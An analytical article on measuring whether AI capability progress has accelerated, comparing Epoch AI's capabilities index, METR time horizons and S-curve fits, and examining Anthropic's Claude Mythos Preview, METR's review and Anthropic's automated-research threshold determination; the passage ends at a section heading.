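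Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023. The reasoning split best described all three trends. The arrival of reasoning models brought a jump in performance, as well as progress two to three times as fast as before.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break.

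The other three results have limits too. The researchers tested whether the best-fitting curve changed when they dropped individual models or short stretches of data. For each measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. The results are therefore better evidence against a constant pace than for a sudden change. A forecaster who accepts the two lines will expect the present pace to continue, while one who prefers the quadratic will expect it to keep rising.

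The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models were important. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to them in September 2024, when the first ones appeared. The split cannot show which part of the new approach mattered, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

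Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. Since September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart when the first reasoning models came out, a jump in level equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

That jump may explain why the earlier bent-line fit put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The two later lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. Because the parts of a bent line have to meet, it must bend somewhere near that crossing, even if nothing unusual happened then. The April date is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

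### Delays and false alarms

Analysts don't know the true pace of AI progress, so they cannot use real data to check how often the method is right. Ho and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated data. In their main example, capability rises steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. The simulation has about 60 models a year, each tested on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities from the scores, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a set threshold.

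The method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when the amount of noise was realistic and every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so a breakthrough that one developer makes and its rivals cannot copy could take longer to detect.

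The method also reported false accelerations. When Ho and colleagues simulated a constant pace, it reported a break 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose the pace doubles in one period out of five and the method always detects it. Out of 100 periods, it would correctly report 20 breaks and falsely report about 30, so about 40% of the reported breaks would be real. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The same caution applies to any slope ratio that a developer reports for its own model, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

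On real scores, the method found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. One result like this is weak evidence alone. The time horizon and the mathematics index strengthen it, but only to the extent that their errors are independent of the ECI's.

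### Testing the November 2025 reports

The programmers who described a break in late 2025 cited Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for these and neighbouring models, with the value of Epoch's reasoning-model trend line on each release date.

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 (fixed) | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 152.4 |
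| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | 153.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 154.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 155.0 |

Opus 4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was by then more than three months old, and 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro did set a record that December, but its score was almost exactly on the trend line.

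The frontier gained only 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5, then 4.8 points in the nine weeks between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, when the usual pace would have given 2.5. The faster gains only made up for the slow months before them, so the rise looks like a jump when measured from October but is ordinary progress when measured from August.

The same is true of OpenAI's main models. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, which came out four weeks earlier. That is over three times the gain the trend predicts, and may be what Peter Steinberger noticed when he called the step massive. But GPT-5.2 scored only 3.3 points higher than GPT-5, which came out four months earlier, and the trend predicts a gain of 4.9 points over that period.

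A lasting change of pace would show up in later records. A straight line fitted to the seven records from September 2024 to October 2025 rises by 12.6 points a year. Extended forward, it predicts Gemini 3 Pro almost exactly but underestimates each of the next five records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. With only seven records to fit, errors of 3 or 4 points would not be surprising. The ECI scores are therefore consistent with a slight speed-up after November, but they show no change close to the size of the one in 2024.

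Someone who used only Anthropic's models would have seen a larger improvement than there was at the frontier, because Anthropic had been well behind and was catching up. Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points higher than Opus 4.1, which was released less than four months earlier. At the usual pace, the gain over that time would have been 4.3 points. Opus 4.5 scored 3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, which Willison went back to for an evening without noticing a difference.

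The ECI may also understate how much programmers gained. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that required identifying places from images. If Opus 4.5 had the same profile, its average would reflect only part of its lead in programming.

METR's time horizon is closer to what programmers do, and Opus 4.5 set a record on that measure. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, described it as the top model in January 2026. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, compared with 214 for GPT-5. That is an increase of log₂(320/214), or 0.58 doublings. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days on the same tasks, so the trend predicts 0.83 doublings in the 109 days between the two releases.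 Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about 380 minutes to stay on the trend.

On METR's older tasks, the comparison comes out the other way.

| | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Doublings predicted for 109 days | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The same pair of models can therefore look better or worse than the trend, depending on the tasks, because the estimates are imprecise. For the older tasks, Epoch AI reproduces confidence intervals of 67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5 and 109 to 1,225 minutes for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 interval spans about three and a half doublings. Some of the errors probably cancel because both models attempted the same tasks, but a shortfall of a quarter of a doubling is still far too small to interpret.

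Neither the time horizon nor the ECI is evidence of a jump above the trend. Both are compatible with models crossing a usefulness threshold for many programmers while the frontier advanced at its usual pace. The mismatch therefore does not show that progress had slowed or that the programmers were wrong.

### Does the scale have natural units?

A slope ratio of 2 has a clear meaning only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The Celsius scale has it, because going from 10 to 20 degrees takes the same amount of heating as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores reliably show only which model is better, not by how much.

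The ECI's step sizes come from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI's formula assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently.

Whether a trend appears to have a break can depend on the unit. Lewis gives the 50% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. (The first figure is a little lower than METR's January estimate.) In minutes, the increase between these two models was larger than all earlier progress combined. In doublings it was 1.3, and on the ECI it was 5 points out of a rise of more than 25 since GPT-4. On a plot of minutes, almost every release would look like an inflection point.

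Lewis also has a specific explanation for the 2024 break. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly testing mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The new benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the old ones. If the tests changed to suit the models, the index could bend upward without general ability improving any faster.

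METR's measure may have a similar fault, because it combines two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single software actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the others are longer projects. Accuracy compounds over the steps of a longer project, so success rates on these rise more steeply as models improve. Lewis finds that the frontier moved from the first group to the second in 2024, when the best models were completing about a quarter of the tasks. The two measures may therefore agree about 2024 because they share this fault.

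Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, but some of it is hard to dismiss. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark and so has no such seam. The two lines that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI also cover almost separate parts of the scale, with records from 126 to 138 for non-reasoning models and from 137 to 162 for reasoning models. If points are easier to gain above 137, reasoning models would appear to improve faster even if they did not.

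Changing the spacing of the scale cannot change the order of the models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2. Reasoning models were clearly ahead regardless of the spacing, although the mix of benchmarks may have favoured them. The 2024 jump in level is therefore better established than the change in slope. The finding that Opus 4.5 was behind Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI also does not depend on the spacing.

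Researchers could test Lewis's explanation by giving models from before and after 2024 the same questions, with a wide range of difficulty and similar discrimination throughout. If the bend remained, the new benchmarks could not have caused it. Ho and colleagues came closest to this test when they dropped benchmarks at random and found that the average pace hardly changed. But random removal does not remove the shift towards reasoning tests, and they were checking the overall slope rather than the break.

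### Training for the test, and running out of test

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are hard to check. The slope ratio of 2 or 3 therefore may not apply to fields such as legal advice or management.

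Developers might also train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some reassurance about individual benchmarks, but the comparison does not test whether developers have favoured whole subjects such as programming, because both groups contain many tests of the same skills.

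Combining benchmarks does not fully solve saturation, because the newest and hardest tests have few good scores to fit. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these tests are. Estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for Fable 5 on the ECI spans 6.4 points, or more than five months of progress, so an analyst could not confirm a small jump from that model alone.

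METR has a similar problem. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. The newer set helped, but its limit is still 16 hours. If a model passed that limit by a wide margin, the chart could not show whether it was on the old trend or far above it.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the older tasks to 131 days on the newer ones. The measured pace was about 26% faster, although the two sets of models largely overlapped. That difference is more than half the size of the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI found in the time horizon in 2024. METR also found that the newer estimates fitted a straight line slightly less well.

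Whether a trend appears to break can also depend on the required success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, but warned that this might reflect METR's choice of programming tasks. One commenter noticed a different pattern in the 80% horizon, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and return to roughly its earlier slope after o3. Another observed that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had caused great excitement, was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart.

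If they are right, the level of reliable performance made a large jump in 2024, but the slope changed only temporarily. However, they were reading a chart by eye, and only a few models had come out since o3. The post predicted that the 50% trend would slow as well, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026, when Fable 5 was slightly above the trend line.

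### S-curves instead of an exponential

Progress could also be about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a single S-curve to METR's older time horizons for 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint, where growth begins to slow (an inflection point in the mathematical sense), fell on 6 June 2025.

Later models exceeded that curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, which this curve places in June 2025. The best horizons then were about 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released the following February, was more than three times that ceiling. Even if the estimate is inflated, as some METR staff reportedly suspected, a ceiling of 200 minutes is no longer plausible.

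Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which two technologies multiply each other's effects:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Growth from the first slows as growth from the second speeds up, so their product can look exponential for years. The researchers prove that a chain of evenly spaced S-curves behaves this way until the last one levels off. In their fit, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026.

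This agrees with Epoch AI's analysis about the recent past, since both attribute much of the progress after 2024 to reasoning. They differ about the future, because a straight line keeps rising while an S-curve levels off. Ge and colleagues' data could not settle the question. They judged each curve by how well it fitted the same AI models they had used to draw it, and their own curves have more parameters than METR's exponential. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives the latest AI models most of the influence, whereas METR fits the logarithm. They acknowledge these limits and present levelling off as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

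Ge and colleagues' second model stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, then begins to flatten. Doubling every seven months from the 162 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about 340 minutes by that date. Opus 4.6 appears to have passed that length five months early, so both forecasts were probably too low. Ge and colleagues could explain the difference by adding another S-curve for a newer technique. That flexibility makes their theory hard to refute. It also limits the theory's use in forecasting, because they leave it to people who know the field to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

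## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Anthropic called the rise in benchmark scores "a striking leap". Largely because of the model's hacking skills, it gave access only to partners that maintain important software. Few outsiders could therefore run the two models side by side, and most of the early evidence came from Anthropic.

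People immediately disagreed about whether the model was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. Better evidence arrived in stages until November, so we can ask what a careful observer could have concluded at each stage.

### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic's safety policy gave it a reason to measure its own pace. The policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which the company crosses if AI compresses two years of progress into one. That requires a slope ratio of at least 2, and AI has to be the cause.

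To measure the pace, Anthropic used the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two indices are not comparable because few results link the internal tests to the public ones. The day after publishing the system card, Anthropic reworded this part to clarify that the scores came from its own index.

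Anthropic then fitted a line with one bend and calculated the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The ratios differ so much because they depend mainly on one late score. Suppose the old line rises by b points a year and a new model lands d points above it, Δ years after the breakpoint. If that model is the only evidence of a change, a bent line that reaches it must have

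new slope = b + d/Δ

Anthropic later estimated the old pace at 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line. The table applies the formula to those figures. Anthropic's own ratios differ slightly because its fit also used the other models.

| Assumed breakpoint | Years before Mythos Preview | New slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | 1.00 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
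| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 0.37 | 29.4 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 0.17 | 48.3 | 3.6 |

The model and its score are the same in every row. Moving the breakpoint closer to the release makes the acceleration look larger, and the scores from before April don't determine where it belongs.

The ratio depends just as much on the announcement date. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the finished model had been ready that day with the same score, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would have been about 11, compared with about 1.4 if Anthropic had held the model back until July.

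The possible explanations also imply very different future leads for Anthropic's best model over the old line. Each row of the next table starts from the same 5.8 points and gives the expected lead.

| Explanation | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump, then the old pace | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Pace 2.2 times as fast since Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Pace 3.6 times as fast since Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 14.5 | 23.2 |

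In April all three fitted equally well. By October the first two would differ by about 8 points, enough to distinguish them with a few good measurements.

### Checks on the fit

Anthropic checked the result in two ways. In the first check, it removed benchmarks and fitted the trend again. This guards against the result depending on a single test on which the new model happens to do extraordinarily well. It gives less protection if many of the tests measure the same skills, because the model's advantage still shows up in the others when one is removed. It also doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of breakpoint.

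The second was a walk-forward check, in which the analyst uses only the data available at each earlier release to test whether that model would have looked like a break. If most of them would have, the same result for a new model is weak evidence of a real break.

Epoch AI's public scores contain an example of such a false alarm. The best non-reasoning models gained 3.9 points between May and late September 2024, a pace of about 11 points a year. Four weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.6 points above the September record, a pace of 21 points a year. An analyst who put the breakpoint in September would have found that the pace had roughly doubled. The next record came in December, at a pace of about 6 points a year. The uncertainty interval for that Sonnet model was almost 9 points wide, so the apparent acceleration could easily have been measurement error.

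Mythos Preview's gain was much larger than 1.6 points, so error is less likely to explain it. But even if no earlier release had raised an alarm, the check would show only that Mythos Preview was unusual. It would not show whether the gain was a level jump or a slope change, because both look equally unusual at first.

### What caused the gain?

A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 could be above or below the policy's threshold of 2, so Anthropic could not rule out a crossing based on pace alone. It instead based its case on the cause of the gains, which it acknowledged were above its previous trend but attributed to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It did not publish the details, and it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

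The timing gives the claim some support. Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to its own development, because staff had no version for general use until late February. Any help from AI must have come mostly from Opus 4.6 and earlier models, which were on or near the old trend.

A larger model is another plausible cause. Leaked material described Mythos as belonging to a new tier above Opus. A company that trains models of roughly one size for years, then trains a much bigger one, should see a level jump, meaning a one-off gain followed by a return to its usual pace, unless it keeps moving up in size. Outsiders could not test this explanation because they lacked reliable figures for the computing power used.

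Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also disagreed about how much AI was already contributing. Anthropic thought the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported was far too small to double its pace of progress. Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which would put the company close to its threshold if the staff had judged their own productivity correctly.

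In May, METR (2026) raised a related objection to the case Anthropic had made in February, before Mythos Preview. In METR's view, the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A model could help hundreds of researchers work faster without being able to replace any of them.

Given the evidence available on 7 April, it was reasonable to believe that Anthropic had made an unusually large gain by its own standards, but there was no good reason to project 67 points a year.

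### Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. It scored about 1 point above a line fitted to eight of the company's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, a gap within the usual error. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the same line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace.

If Anthropic had discovered something that improved all its models, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too. Its ordinary score therefore favours an explanation specific to Mythos Preview, such as size. The latest Claude model is also not necessarily the right next point on the chart. Opus 4.7 was newer than Mythos Preview but less capable, so it did not move the frontier and could not change the slope ratio.

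Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before they started. Anthropic may also have used Mythos Preview to help train Opus 4.7, in which case the smaller model needed that help to stay on the trend line. In mid-April, a forecaster had good reason to consider a level jump more likely, but would have needed to wait several months for a model built mostly with Mythos Preview's help to judge whether research had sped up.

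### On trend or six months ahead?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public ECI scale and got a less impressive result. His chart contained at least one apparent error, since its score for the older Claude 3 Opus did not match the published one. The writer Benjamin Todd surveyed a wider set of indicators in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI had not released an official ECI score for Mythos Preview, but Todd reported that outsiders believed the model was on trend on that index. On Anthropic's index, he interpreted the model's score as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

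A commenter pointed out that both readings came from Anthropic's published AECI scores. The readings therefore could not confirm or refute each other the way two separate sets of tests could.

A linear change of scale should not have made the jump disappear. If every AECI score x becomes a + kx on the public scale, the slope of the old trend line and Mythos Preview's distance above it are both multiplied by k, so the model would still be 5.8/13.6 of a year ahead, or about five months. For the model to return to the trend, the conversion must have stretched some parts of the scale more than others, or the analyst must have compared it with a different trend.

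The second possibility would explain a lot. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, while the public trend line follows the best models from any developer. Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the public trend when it came out. If points were equivalent on both scales and the two lines were parallel, a 5.8-point gain would have put Anthropic 1.5 points above that trend. Anthropic would have made a real jump, mostly by catching up, while the frontier advanced only slightly faster than usual. This is only a rough estimate because the scales aren't really comparable, but it is consistent with Claude Fable 5's public score, which was slightly above the trend in June.

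Todd's revenue figures show a similar effect. He estimated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10 times a year and OpenAI's 3 to 4 times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company earns 90 and multiplies its revenue by 3.5 each year, while another earns 10 and multiplies its revenue by 10. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep its rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue. If it can, the industry's growth will have accelerated because of Anthropic's existing trend, not a new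 one that began with Mythos Preview.

### Hacking and long tasks

The evidence for a jump was stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate cyber index, which mostly measures how well a model can construct exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

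This index is better evidence than the AECI in some ways, because an outside group chose the tests and the calculation. It also includes a rival's model, so the comparison does not depend only on Anthropic's history. But it covers a narrow set of skills, the same ones that led Anthropic to restrict the release. A seven-month lead in writing exploits cannot simply be added to the general forecast, or assumed for legal work or biology.

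GPT-5.5 was also above the cyber trend, though by a different amount, which makes it harder to treat Claude Mythos Preview as a single outlier. Both developers might have gained from a shared technique, or progress across the field might have sped up. Two models are too few to tell which, just as one was too few to establish Anthropic's slope.

METR's time-horizon measurement doesn't show whether Mythos Preview departed from the earlier trend. METR estimated that an early version had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the limit of what its tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and with the old doubling time of 131 days, that would have grown to about 16.5 hours two months later. The result is therefore consistent with steady progress, but also with a horizon several times as long. An 87-hour figure that circulated at the time was extrapolated from the AECI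 rather than measured.

An observer with all this evidence in early summer could have been fairly confident of a large jump in hacking ability and a smaller general jump for Anthropic. It was still unclear whether the company's pace had changed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which added a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

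The public statement was compatible with that number but left forecasters with a very wide range. A year's work would produce about 14 months of progress at the old pace if research had sped up by a factor of 1.2, and nearly 24 months if it had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, after reading private data, so an outsider in August could not have made the same judgement. The reasonable response in August was to raise the probability of a slope change while keeping a wide range for its size.

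By September, the official estimates of the speed-up had begun to change. thezvi recalls that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, and he cites a figure of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Both figures came from the models' developer and may have shared the same errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates.

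### METR's assessment of 5 November

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used Anthropic's internal data to measure how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

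METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and past progress depended heavily on growing amounts of computing power. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in one, though they continued to disagree among themselves.

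If the old line still rises by 13.6 points a year, a year at 1.9 times that pace puts Anthropic about 12 points above it. Of the explanations that were still possible in April, the middle one, a pace 2.2 times as fast since Opus 4.5, implied a similar gap of 13.7 points, while the steepest implied 23. Anthropic's lower slope ratio of 1.86 was therefore a much better guide than its higher one of 4.3, although nobody could have known that from the scores available in April.

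A single jump fits less well. If Mythos Preview had added 5.8 points once and progress had otherwise continued as before, Anthropic would have made about 1.4 years of progress in the year. A line fitted to evenly spaced models would then give a slope ratio between 1.4 and 1.5, at the bottom of METR's interval. The November evidence therefore favours some lasting increase in pace but does not rule out a large step with only a modest speed-up around it.

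The confidence interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the combined trend a worse guide.

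Even a modest understatement would account for the whole gap. Suppose Anthropic's true pace was 13.6 points a year until October 2025 and 1.4 times that afterwards. If the index scored its October 2025 models 3 points too low but the first and last models correctly, the measured pace would be 11.7 points a year before that month and 22 after it, a ratio of about 1.9. The ratio rises this much because the same error flattens the slope before the breakpoint and steepens the slope after it.

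METR warns that it may also be underestimating the acceleration if it gives too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. The AECI, too, has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. However, the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

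### Do unreleased models show a slope?

METR's estimate includes models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September, and Model 4 in September–October.

According to thezvi, the public models alone could support the view that progress made a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models make that view untenable. Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, similarly argues that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. The April test had too few late data points. Three more models well above the old trend line would be hard to explain by one lucky score, and if the pace has really risen, each should lie further above the line than the last.

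The difference seems smaller from thezvi's numbers than from his wording. He says that adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even without them, the estimate was above the 1.4 or 1.5 that a single 5.8-point step would produce, so the public models did not clearly support a lone step. The increase of 0.2 is also small compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of dates could also account for some of the difference. Charts normally place released models at their release dates. If an analyst places an unreleased model at the end of its training, three months before it would have been released, then at 13.6 points a year its height above the old line increases by 3.4 points. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 12 points that METR's ratio implies. Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use before Anthropic announced it. A fair test would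 date every model by the same event.

Forecasting what customers will be able to use next spring requires data on releases, which depend on prices, safety reviews and the company's willingness to sell. The internal models are more relevant to how quickly Anthropic can improve its technology, because a chart of released products will show a change late. The unreleased models make a slope change seem more likely than it did in April, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence depends on them without their scores and exact dates.

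### How much was due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This counts against the idea that Anthropic simply began to spend more quickly. Size could still explain Mythos Preview, because a company can increase its compute steadily while putting an unusual amount of it into one model.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's April account of what caused Mythos Preview's gain may therefore have been right, even if AI later became the main reason for the company's faster pace.

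The 80% figure also helps explain why people disagree about the policy threshold. If the old pace is 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI. Adding AI's contribution to the old pace gives 1.8, while dividing the present pace by the pace without AI gives about 1.7. Both are below the threshold of 2. With a present pace of 2.5 and the same share, the two methods give 2.2 and about 1.9, on opposite sides of the threshold. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

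METR saw no bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress within a year. It was not confident of this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was still mainly assisting researchers rather than doing the research alone.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all point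 to faster progress.

### Anthropic's reply and its new determination

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

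Anthropic's official position changed by the end of the week. An earlier version of the prospectus for its planned public share sale had said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In an amendment of 10 November, the company said it had now determined that the threshold was met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on how its existing models had performed.

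The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The determination is useful to a forecaster mainly as the opinion of people who have seen the redacted evidence. It should not count as another measurement of pace alongside METR's 1.9, because both draw on Anthropic's internal data and the determination also includes a prediction. That prediction can be tested in April 2027, when Anthropic's best model should be around 20 points above the old AECI line if the pace has really doubled, or still about 6 points above it if Mythos Preview was a single jump.

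## Whether people stop using older models

Most of the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, and most testimony about other releases came from people who chose to write about them. Usage records don't depend on either source, and gateways can provide them. A gateway is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection, so its operator can see which models customers keep using after a new one appears.

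These records measure how much newer models have replaced older ones. Better capabilities can cause that shift, but so can price, default settings and the forced retirement of older models. A forecaster has to rule out those other causes before treating the shift as evidence of a capability jump.

### Vercel's six-week half-life

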